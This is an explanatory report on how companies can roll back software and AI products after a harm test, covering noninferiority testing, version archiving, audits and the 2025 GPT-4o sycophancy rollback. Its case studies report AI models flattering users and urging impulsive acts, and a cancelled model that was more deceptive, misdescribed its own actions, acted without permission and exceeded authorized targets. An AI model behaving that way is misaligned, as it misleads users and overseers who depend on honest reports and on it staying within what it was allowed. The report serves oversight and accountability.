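Drug researchers call this problem biocreep. They often accept a new drug that is slightly less effective than the standard one, for example because it has fewer side effects. If drug B is not much worse than drug A, and drug C is not much worse than drug B, drug C may still be a lot worse than drug A. *A victim of its own progress* describes this risk for drugs that prevent migraines. Medical devices are a closer parallel to software, because manufacturers release them in generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the concern that researchers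 may test new stents and heart valves only against the previous generation and accept some loss of effectiveness each time.

How often biocreep happens is less clear. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's auditors, examined 18 drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved mainly on noninferiority evidence and found no sign of biocreep. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and each later trial compared a new drug with an approved one, requiring it to keep at least half of the older drug's benefit. When each drug worked equally well from one trial to the next, at most 6% of the chains led to the approval of a drug with little or no benefit, and in most settings almost none did. When the share of patients who could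 benefit fell steadily, the figure reached 16%.

The simulation that most resembles software gave worse results. Its new drugs tended to be slightly less effective than the current standard, rather than being drawn at random from a fixed pool. In one setting, this raised the share of chains that approved a nearly useless drug from zero to 23%. Developers make a new version by modifying the current one, so its effects will usually be close to the current version's. If they choose changes because they increase viewing time, the changes may also tend to be slightly harmful. Most of the simulations also had a safeguard that quarterly version tests would lack. The comparison drug was the approved drug that looked most effective so far, whereas a company that restarts its holdout every quarter always compares against the newest version.

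Passing a noninferiority test is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the margin is designed to let small losses through. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, took the margins and sample sizes from 174 real trials and simulated which treatments would pass. They assumed that 69% of new treatments were at least slightly worse than the old ones. Among the treatments that passed, an average of 52% were worse. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, and it fell to 36% when they assumed that only half of new treatments were worse.

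### Using a fixed baseline

The usual remedy for biocreep is to keep the same comparison. FDA officials told GAO that after approving a drug on noninferiority evidence, they would most likely expect later trials to use the same comparison drug, unless the new drug had proved superior. For the video app, this means comparing every version with version 1. If the app gets worse by 0.4 points a quarter, it will be 0.8 points worse than version 1 in the second quarter and 1.2 points worse in the third. With 62,000 answers in each group, the evaluator has a slightly better than even chance of proving harm above the margin in the second quarter and a 99% chance in the third.

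The exception for superior drugs would also be useful here. If version 26 turned out to be clearly better for people than version 1, it could become the new baseline, and users would keep most of the improvement. But a company that made its product healthier would face a stricter test from then on, so it might prefer not to find out whether a new version was better.

A fixed baseline gets harder to maintain as it ages. After three years, people in the holdout would have an app that looked dated and lacked features their friends had. Some would leave, and others would open a second account to get the new version. Even a little switching matters. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants in a drug trial switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing the drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

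The company could instead start a new holdout every year and carry the old result forward. If version 52 is 0.3 points worse than version 1, the next holdout starts on version 52 with only 0.2 points of the margin left. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that researchers tie their margins at least partly to the original placebo trials. But the uncertainty accumulates. One comparison with 62,000 people in each group is uncertain by about 0.28 points in either direction, and a chain of four by about 0.56. After four comparisons, the company couldn't rule out a total worsening of half a point even if every one had shown no change, so it would need larger surveys each year.

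Staggered holdouts reduce this problem because the evaluator can compare several versions directly. Medical researchers have used the same idea to find out how short a course of treatment can be. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all the lengths in one trial. This avoids biocreep, the gradual loss of effectiveness that can build up when each slightly shorter course is tested only against the last one that passed.

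### Does a pass expire?

Version 13 passed its test in March, but the same code might fail in September if its users have changed. Suppose it raises the rate of positive screens by two percentage points among users under 16 and has no effect on anyone else. If 5% of users were under 16 in March, the average increase was 0.1 points, and the version passed. If the app then became popular in schools and that share rose to 30%, the average increase would be 0.6 points, and the version would fail.

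In drug research, the constancy assumption is the belief that an old result still holds. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) lists things that can undermine it, such as better accompanying care, changes in how doctors diagnose a disease, and different doses. For the video app, the list might include changes in the age of its users, the videos creators upload, and the other apps on people's phones.

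Drug regulators deal with this case by case. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) tells companies to compare the patients and results in a new trial with those in the old ones, and to use a stricter margin if they expect the assumption to fail. It adds that the margin may no longer be appropriate if the older drug performs differently than expected. This works when experts have months to study an application, but a company that has just failed a test needs to know its target right away. The company would also probably argue that nothing important had changed since its most recent pass.

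A fixed expiry date for a passing test result is cruder but leaves less to argue about. Twelve months seems reasonable, mainly because it is the longer of the two holdout periods that Lubin and colleagues suggest, but no strong evidence favors it over nine or eighteen months. After the pass expires, the holdout version becomes the better choice for a rollback, since the evidence for it comes from the same survey that the current version failed.

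### Tested for what?

A company could truthfully say it had tested version 38. Software companies check releases for crashes, security holes and slow loading, and they run A/B tests to see whether people watch more. None of these tests show whether a version makes people depressed. If "tested" included ordinary software testing, the last tested version would nearly always be the previous release, and rolling back to it would achieve very little.

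Even a test for harm covers only the harm it measured. When a new drug is compared with an older one, the European Medicines Agency treats similar effectiveness and similar safety as separate objectives, and the margin for each needs its own justification. Similarly, version 13's pass on depression is no evidence about bullying. If the September failure had been on bullying, and the evaluator had started measuring bullying only in June, version 13 would be as untested as version 38.

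A rollback can also bring back an old problem. For example, version 13 may have let strangers message children until version 20 stopped this. Returning to version 13 because it scored well on depression would then be a serious mistake. A version that has failed any harm measure in the rules shouldn't be a rollback target, even if it passed the measure that triggered the rollback.

Finally, there may be no single version 13. So many experiments run at once that two people who open the app on the same day often have different features. The March result averages over all those combinations. To know what passed, the evaluator needs a record of which experiments were running, how many people were in each, and which countries, devices and age settings the survey covered.

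### A model definition

A workable definition has to specify the measure, the population, the result, the date and the scope. For the video app, the rollback target could be the most recent version that meets all of these conditions:

1. An independent evaluator assessed it on the same harm measure that the current version failed.
2. The assessment used a random sample of all users, with enough people from each group that has to pass separately.
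3. The result ruled out a worsening above the harm margin, compared with the fixed baseline, for users as a whole and for each of those groups.
4. The evaluator finished collecting answers no more than 12 months ago.
5. The assessment covered the countries, devices and age settings where the company will restore the version, and the evaluator kept a record of the experiments running at the time.

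A version is ineligible if it has failed on any harm measure in the rules. If no version qualifies, the company rolls back to the holdout version, including any changes it made to the holdout for ethical reasons, unless that version is also ineligible. The evaluator assesses the restored version again after 13 weeks.

In September, version 38 fails the first condition because nobody assessed it for harm. Version 26 fails the third because its result was inconclusive. Version 13 passed on the right measure six months earlier, so the company returns to it if the survey included enough teenagers and heavy users.

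Small changes to the story would change the rollback target. If the company had kept a holdout on version 26, and a large survey of that group in September had ruled out harm above the margin, the target would be version 26 and the company would keep 13 more releases. If the product had failed on bullying, and nobody had measured bullying before June, the target would be version 1 unless version 26 had passed on that measure. The target would also be version 1 if the first assessment had failed.

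The definition doesn't help much with slow harms. If a February release caused the harm, version 13 still qualifies as the last tested version, and rolling back to it will restore the problem. The new assessment after 13 weeks might detect this, but only if a holdout is still on version 1. The company therefore has to keep that holdout after the rollback, even though it will be tempted to move everyone to the same version.

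## What must a company keep in order to restore an earlier version?

After the video app fails its September test, the company can return to March's version 13 only if it still has that version. The source code is easy to keep, because programmers routinely save every past state of it. But what a user sees also depends on other things, some of which change every minute and some of which belong to other companies.

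### The parts of a version

A recommendation feed picks videos in stages. One model narrows millions of videos to thousands, and others rank those by predicting whether the user will like them, comment on them or follow the creator. Settings determine how much each prediction counts. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, some of which order comments or choose notifications, and launches more than ten a week. At that rate, over 260 model launches would separate two versions six months apart.

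A chatbot depends on its weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. It also depends on the company's system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. The company also runs safety filters and may have a router that sends each question to one of several models. For chatbots that carry out tasks for users, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also includes tools, permissions and approval policies in what a company may need to recover.

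| Component | Can the company restore it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code, settings and feature switches | Exactly | Old code may not work with current data |
| System prompt, routing rules and safety filters | Exactly, if the company saved every change | Old filters may miss newer kinds of abuse |
| Weights of a chatbot's model | Exactly, if the company has the files | A company that rents its model doesn't have them |
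| Weights of a continuously trained feed | Approximately | March's weights contain nothing about newer videos |
| Search index | Approximately | It has to match the old model but cover current content |
| Outside services | Only if the supplier still offers the same version | The supplier decides when to retire it |
| Stored user data | Not without losing newer data | People have six more months of messages and videos |
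| What creators make and users are used to | No | Both have changed in response to later versions |

Restoring old user data would delete everything people have done since, so a rollback normally leaves the current data in place. That choice matters more for a chatbot that remembers past conversations, because the restored model may draw on notes that a newer one wrote. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends giving model weights, search indexes and memory logs separate version numbers and tracking how they depend on one another. The company can then restore the old model and decide separately what to do about the memories.

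Restoring an earlier version is harder when a company rents its model, as many companies with chatbots do. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the company requests it by name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns against using a general name such as "gpt-4o" instead of a dated one such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", because the provider can change the weights, prompts and filters behind the general name without notice. Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A company that used this name throughout would have no way to request an earlier release.

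A dated model name works only until the provider retires the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that nobody can replicate research on a closed model after that. A company likewise can't restore a product version that depends on the retired model. It needs a contract that keeps the model available for as long as it might need to restore that version. Otherwise, it should use a model with public weights and keep its own copy.

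### A feed that never stops learning

The hardest component to restore is a recommendation model that trains continuously on what people watch. According to Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), new weights took three to six hours to reach users in 2021–2022 and about a minute by 2025. If the video app updated its model every minute and each update counted as a release, it would have 1,440 versions a day. Meta also found that many models work well with a mixture of old and new weights, so a machine may serve users while only part of its model is up to date.

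It makes more sense to treat routine retraining as part of a version. Version 13 would then be March's training program, objectives and settings, together with a copy of the weights from the week of the survey. Retraining on today's views wouldn't create a new version, but training the model to predict comments instead of likes would. The weakness of this rule is that new data alone can change how a feed behaves, which is another reason to let a passing result expire.

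Keeping every update would be impractical. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at ByteDance, which created TikTok, where more than 10% of the values in the tables representing users and items changed within ten minutes. The paper also cites a 200-terabyte model at Kuaishou, another video app. If a model of that size changed at ByteDance's rate, saving every change would take at least 2,900 terabytes a day. Saving one full copy for each quarterly test would take 800 terabytes a year.

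In September, the company could load March's weights and freeze them, but the model would not have been trained on the videos and users that arrived in the past six months. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell quickly when a model received no updates, so the feed would probably become much worse at finding videos people wanted. Some people might watch less and feel better, but that would be an effect of an out-of-date feed, and version 13 was up to date when it passed its test.

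The company can bring the restored model up to date by loading March's weights, running March's training program and letting the model learn from what people watch after the rollback. The feed would be poor at first, and its early data would still reflect habits from version 39, but over time it should become more like what version 13 would have been. This is better than training the model on everything people watched between March and September, because they watched those videos on versions 14 to 39. If a June release got people scrolling late at night, the records would include more late-night videos, and the restored model would learn to recommend them.

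A holdout that had stayed on version 13 would be better still, because its model would have kept learning and the company could give that model to everyone. The company would have to decide in advance whose data the model learns from, though. Learning only from the holdout would give it data from a few hundred thousand users instead of ten million, while learning from everyone would teach it habits that later versions created.

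The settings that determine how much a predicted comment counts compared with a predicted like matter most for harm, and they may be the easiest part of a feed to restore because they are just a few numbers. If version 39 made people unhappy because it favored videos that start arguments, restoring the old settings might remove much of the harm, even if the prediction model's weights were only roughly right.

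### Why the search index has to match

To find suitable videos quickly, a feed represents each user and each video as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for videos whose numbers are close to the user's. The index stores the videos' embeddings. A user embedding from one version of a model can't be compared with a video embedding from another. Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026) reports that in the company's older systems, the quality of the results dropped when the user model moved to version 2 while the index was still on version 1, and later ranking could not repair it.

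Restoring March's model therefore means calculating a new embedding for every current video. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) describes this process for a product search system, which keeps the existing model and index running together until the new index is complete. If the video app did the same, users would stay on version 39 for a while after the rollback order.

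Limited capacity usually forces companies to retire old embeddings, and moving other models to the new versions can take months or quarters, according to *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025). The paper's solution is a formula that converts new embeddings into approximate old ones. These approximations performed as well as the originals in A/B tests. The formula might let an old ranking model run on a current index, though the company would still have to test the result for harm.

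SilverTorch solves the matching problem by putting the index inside the model, so the company saves one file instead of several that must match. But Meta also updates that model in memory between full copies, so the saved file isn't exactly what users had at a given moment.

### The version record

When the March survey begins, the company can't know whether version 13 will pass. It has to create the record anyway.

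The company must first keep a list of every component: the code, each model's weights, the settings, the position of every feature switch, the prompts and filters, and the names and dates of any rented models. The list should include each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern method, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. The company then signs the list digitally, which shows who made it and that nobody has altered it since. The company could still sign a more convenient list later, so the evaluator should receive a copy of the original as soon as it is signed. A single number can identify the whole list, as is done for approved software in cars.

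The company also has to keep the files themselves, because a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't recreate a deleted file. If a pass expires after 12 months and tests are quarterly, the company needs full copies of at most five assessed versions at a time, plus the holdout version. Even if the weights for each version took up 200 terabytes, the six copies would need about 1,200 terabytes. For the releases in between, the company can keep just the code and settings, which are small and will help it look for the cause of a harm.

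Orders to preserve evidence don't necessarily preserve what a company needs to restore an earlier version. EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act* reports that in January 2025 the European Commission told X to keep internal documents and information about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of the year. The Commission later extended the order, which a spokesperson quoted in GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* explained as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them." Such documents could show an investigator what X changed and why, but a company can't run a feed from documents that only describe it. An order meant to make a rollback possible should require working copies of the software.

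Each test result then needs a link to the exact version tested. AI companies' public safety reports mostly lack this link. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact model it had tested, and even some of its figures came from other internal versions. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main", while customers request dated versions, and the report doesn't link the two. The study used only public information, so the companies may have better records internally.

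Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each one by a hash and keeps old ones available. Someone who records the hash during a test can check later whether they are getting the same files, assuming Replicate reports its hashes honestly.

The last part of the record is a log of who received which version and when. If a user answers the depression screen on March 31, the evaluator needs to know which version that person was using during the previous two weeks. For a chatbot, the log may have to cover individual answers, because two questions from the same person can go to different models. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt" for each answer, with facts such as the time, which model the customer requested, which one replied, and whether it was a backup. Schmalbach reviewed the documentation of eight platforms and serving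 tools and found that most had parts of such a receipt but none had a complete one. For a test of a whole product, the company could replace names with random codes and delete the log when the test result expires.

### Reproducible builds and bills of materials

Programmers write source code, and other software turns it into the program that runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets the same program, byte for byte. An auditor could then build version 13 independently and compare its hash with that of the archived program. If the hashes matched, the archived program came from the code the auditor had read, with nothing added.

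A company may not be able to recreate an earlier model by training it again. Training a large model involves huge numbers of calculations on many chips at once, and small differences in their order can produce different weights. The training data may also be gone, for instance because users have deleted their videos. The company should therefore save the weights themselves.

A software bill of materials lists the outside components in a program and their versions. Before the company brings back version 13, it can check the list for components found to have security holes since March, though it can't restore the program from the list alone. A model bill of materials lists the earlier model that a model came from, the training data and the training software. That would help if, say, version 13's safety filter relied on a model and the model's supplier had since withdrawn it.

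### When new data stops old code from working

Suppose accounts in version 13 were either public or private, and a summer release added a third setting, "friends only." By September two million people have chosen it. Version 13's code has no rule for this setting. If restored, it might crash or, much worse, treat all of those accounts as public.

Changes in how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason that Amazon can't roll back an update, according to Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. Even a very small change can prevent a rollback. If servers signal each other every five seconds to show they are working, and an update changes the interval to ten, servers with the old code will treat the updated ones as failed.

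Amazon makes such changes in two steps. In the video app, version 20 would add code that can read "friends only" but wouldn't let anyone choose it. Once every server had version 20, version 21 would turn the option on. If version 21 caused trouble, the company could go back to version 20, which can read the new setting, but not to version 19. Amazon usually waits a few days between the steps to make sure it won't need to undo the first one.

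A few days is enough to detect crashes, but a harm that takes months to detect may force the company to return to a version from before both steps. It then has to add the missing code to version 13, or convert the data into a form version 13 can read. It could, for example, make every "friends only" account private and save people's original choices for later. Someone has to choose the conversion for each change, because making those accounts public would be just as easy technically. The company should write the conversion when it makes the change, while the programmers still remember how the data works, and record any code it adds to version 13.

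The company also has to keep old code from damaging new data. If version 13 opens a profile, changes the name and saves only the fields it recognizes, it will erase any fields that later versions added. Amazon tries to avoid this by writing software that leaves unfamiliar fields in place.

Feature switches can avoid much of this work. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, notes that a company can turn off a troublesome feature without rolling back its software. If all 26 releases since version 13 had switches, the company could set every switch to its March position and keep its current code, which can read the current data and has the latest security fixes. But programmers tend to delete old code once a new feature is established, and a switch can't go back to code that has been deleted. The company would have to keep the old code for as long as it might need to return to version 13.

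Switches also help with the part of the app that runs on people's phones. The company can't reinstall March's app on ten million phones itself, and phones often block the installation of older software. If it published March's code as a new update, some people would take weeks to install it. A switch that the app checks each time it opens takes effect much faster.

### Returning gradually, and practicing first

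For its riskiest model updates, Meta first loads the new weights on 10% of its machines and watches them for 15 minutes, so that a mistake affects few people. Returning to version 13 after six months should get the same caution, because it changes the product as much as any new release.

AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes restoring old code on a third of the machines at a time, or keeping two identical sets of machines so that the company can prepare the idle set and then redirect users to it. The second method makes the switch quick but requires twice the equipment. At Instagram, a new model might need 500 copies when there wasn't room to run 500 more, so engineers moved about 20% of the traffic to the new model, shut down some of the old copies and repeated the process. Meta has since automated this, but it describes reverting as burdensome, with each stage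 taking hours. For a harm that took months to appear, a few days' delay probably matters less than avoiding an outage.

A gradual return can also show whether the rollback works, if the company chooses at random who goes back first and compares them with those still waiting. If version 13 lowers the rate of positive depression screens from 10.9% to 10.1%, the evaluator would need about 25,000 answers from each group for a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. With a fifth of users responding, 125,000 people would have to wait, or just over 1% of all users. They would have to stay on the worse version long enough for a difference between the groups to appear, so making them wait isn't acceptable if the harm is severe.

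Amazon practices rollbacks in a test environment. Engineers install the new version on about half of the machines, then on all of them, and then restore the old version in the same stages, while simulated users keep reading and saving data. Amazon learned from past failures to make the test realistic. One test environment had only one server for each service, so old and new code never ran at the same time, and the test missed errors that later occurred with real customers.

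A company subject to a rollback rule would need to rehearse returning to a much older version, because it would learn almost nothing about restoring version 13 by only going from version 39 to version 38. After each quarterly test, it could start the current rollback target on a copy of today's data and record how long this took, what broke and which information was lost.

An ordinary rollback system may let a company go back only one version. Google's *Roll back a launched Matter integration* sets this limit for smart home devices that use Matter, a shared standard that lets devices from different manufacturers work together. A manufacturer can roll back its integration with Google's system from version 3 to version 2, but not then to version 1, and it can't roll back a first version at all. The abandoned version loses its certification, and the manufacturer can never launch it again. These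 rules suit a device that stops responding after an update. Under the same rules, the video app could return only to version 38, which nobody has tested for harm.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor can find out whether a company could carry out a rollback without waiting for a failed test. The following checks would take days or weeks, and a company could fail any of them even if nothing was wrong with its product.

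| Check | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the hashes of the archived files and compare them with the evaluator's copy of the list | Missing or altered files |
| Build the program again from its source code | Code in the program that isn't in the source |
| Pick 100 survey answers and ask which version each person had in the two weeks before | Gaps in the log |
| Start the old version on a copy of current data | Data that the old code can't read or would damage |
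| Send it requests saved during the original test and compare the results | Parts that the list left out |
| Ask suppliers how long they will keep each rented model | Components that could disappear |
| Time a full rehearsal | Whether the company could meet a deadline |

Comparing saved requests is the most informative check, because an accurate list can still leave something out. For a feed, the auditor should use the archived weights and index from March, before the model is trained on new data. Meta already uses a similar method, replaying recorded real traffic to measure how much load a new model can handle. The auditor could use test accounts to avoid storing real people's histories.

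A chatbot's results won't match perfectly, because even without deliberate randomness, the same model can give slightly different results for the same request, depending on which other requests the computer is handling and which chips it uses. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that allows for this. The test sends a model the single letter "x" many times, records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or word fragments, and checks whether the averages have shifted by more than chance would explain. In experiments, it could detect a single step of additional training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices used in the paper.

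Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 hosted models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models. They couldn't confirm the changes, and the test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and providers did so for only 23% of the models the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services. An auditor with legal access could require a company to reveal the probabilities, and could run the same test on the archived model and the restored one. If the results differed greatly, the auditor would have reason to ask the company what else had changed.

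## What has happened when companies reversed a release?

In April 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an earlier model days after giving them a new one. The company published two accounts that describe in some detail how a bad version got through testing and how the company reversed the release.

### OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning its answers pleased people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

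To train a model like this, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In what it called an early assessment, published only a week after the update, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed the problem, which is Lubin and Gilbert's argument for testing whole products.

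OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared questions instead of real users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. The company had trained the model partly to earn approval and then checked whether users approved, a test on which a sycophantic model should do well.

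Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had specifically asked them to look for. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call."

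A suitable measure of harm would have required little data. If independent raters had judged 10% of the old model's conversations to be sycophantic, ruling out a rise of five percentage points would have taken about 620 conversations from each version, all from different users, by the sample-size formula used earlier for depression screens. The margin can be much wider than for depression because raters can judge the model's behavior directly and a training change can alter that behavior a lot. The test would not measure anyone's health, but it would probably have been enough to delay this launch.

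### Four days to act, and one more to finish

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Its staff monitored user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they started a full rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Most users therefore had the update for three to five days.

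The new system prompt was a forward fix, a repair made with a new release. It quickly reduced much of the harm while OpenAI prepared the slower rollback. If a rule had forced OpenAI to choose between the two remedies, users would have faced the worse behavior for longer.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction still doesn't measure harm, since someone could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that was making them more isolated.

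In its second account, OpenAI made more specific promises. It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let some users try models early. It would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It would also announce small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

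### Was the restored version any safer?

OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version. This made sense because the problem appeared within days of one large update. The previous release is usually a poor version to return to when harm develops slowly.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released either model, so the version it restored had never had to pass one. The company described that version as "more balanced," but that compares it with an unusually bad update. Neither of the company's accounts includes any measurement of how users fared on the two versions.

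The older version may also have been unsafe. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written shortly afterward, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the April update made this problem much worse but did not start it. The evidence is anecdotal, and the commentary acknowledges that nobody knew how often this happened. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, from July 2025, responded to a New York Times article about a chatbot whose answers had sent people "spiraling," and suggested that the area might need more oversight.

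A lawsuit also makes it hard to assume that the rollback returned people to a safe product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that months of conversations with GPT-4o contributed to his death by suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. The boy died on April 11, two weeks before the faulty update, so the complaint concerns earlier versions, perhaps including the one that OpenAI restored. The allegations are about one person and can't show what the model did to its users as a group.

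The episode is good evidence that a company can restore a chatbot's earlier behavior quickly, but much weaker evidence that doing so makes people better off. To learn whether it does, OpenAI would have had to measure the same outcomes in randomly chosen users of both versions, probably for longer than five days.

### When users wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users objected. ChatGPT had let people pick a model from a menu, but after the change, software chose a variant of GPT-5 for each request. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes users who found the new model cold or whose carefully built routines stopped working. Some announced that they had canceled their subscriptions.

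The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for some subscribers. By August 12, all paying users could select it from the menu (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman as writing that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake. Bringing GPT-4o back was probably easy because OpenAI had kept running its older models for software developers.

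This was a partial rollback, since GPT-5 stayed in place and GPT-4o came back only as an option. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* does not list the free version among the plans that included GPT-4o.

Even so, it suggests how people might react to a rollback. In April, user feedback helped reveal that a new version of GPT-4o was too agreeable. In August, users complained that its replacement wasn't warm enough. These may have been different people, but a company that changes a popular product in either direction should expect some users to want the other version. Their complaints are poor evidence about harm. OpenAI (2026) reports that people who asked for GPT-4o liked its warmth and conversational style and needed time to move creative work to a new model. Warmth can benefit users, but it may be hard to separate from the flattery that caused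 trouble in April.

Letting anyone who objects to a rollback keep the newer version may reduce complaints, but it could defeat the rollback's purpose if the harm falls mainly on heavy users. Suppose the video app returned to version 13, but the heaviest 1% of its ten million users all stayed on version 39. Their choice would hardly affect the average result, but these 100,000 people, who might be most at risk, would be no better off.

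OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. Altman had promised "plenty of notice," and some users probably didn't think 15 days was plenty. The company explained that newer models now had more personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people would have liked to keep it, because free users couldn't choose it from the menu. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, 0.1% would still be 500,000 people.

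OpenAI also removed GPT-4o in stages. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, and developers kept access after that. ChatGPT moved existing conversations to newer models, so anyone who reopened one would get replies from a different model. A rollback would move conversations to an older model, which is another reason to tell users beforehand.

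### A release that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to follow GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, and to carry out harder tasks with less human help. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), it also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

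The new model was less "lazy," OpenAI's term for giving up on a task too easily. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. The case resembles the April 2025 decision, in which a model did well on some measures but raised doubts on another. This time the doubts came from formal tests, and they led OpenAI to cancel the launch. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches, and had promised to change that. The cancellation is some evidence that it did.

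Stopping a release is much simpler than reversing one. Users of GPT-6 Astra kept the model they had, so OpenAI didn't have to restore old files or convert new data, and nobody lost a version they had come to like. GPT-6 Astra was also a better version to stay on than the one OpenAI restored in 2025, because the company had tested it for a closely related fault. OpenAI's test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. How reassuring that result is depends on the number of attempts. Even after 100 attempts without a failure, a true rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible.

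The downside of stopping seems to have been modest. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, on November 17. If that model served the purpose planned for GPT-6.1, users waited roughly two to seven weeks longer, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

Outsiders still can't judge how bad the canceled model was. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not identify. Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford thought such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process, and warned that training a model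 to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said tests of one AI agent can't always predict how a group of them will behave.

Baronchelli's point applies to people too. OpenAI could find deception before launch because it appears in tests that last minutes or hours. No such test can show that a product will make teenagers a little unhappier over six months. A company can expose fewer people to that kind of harm by releasing the product slowly, but some people have to use it before anyone can measure the harm.

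### A reversal that made things worse

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a faulty software release. Its engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by going back to the old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

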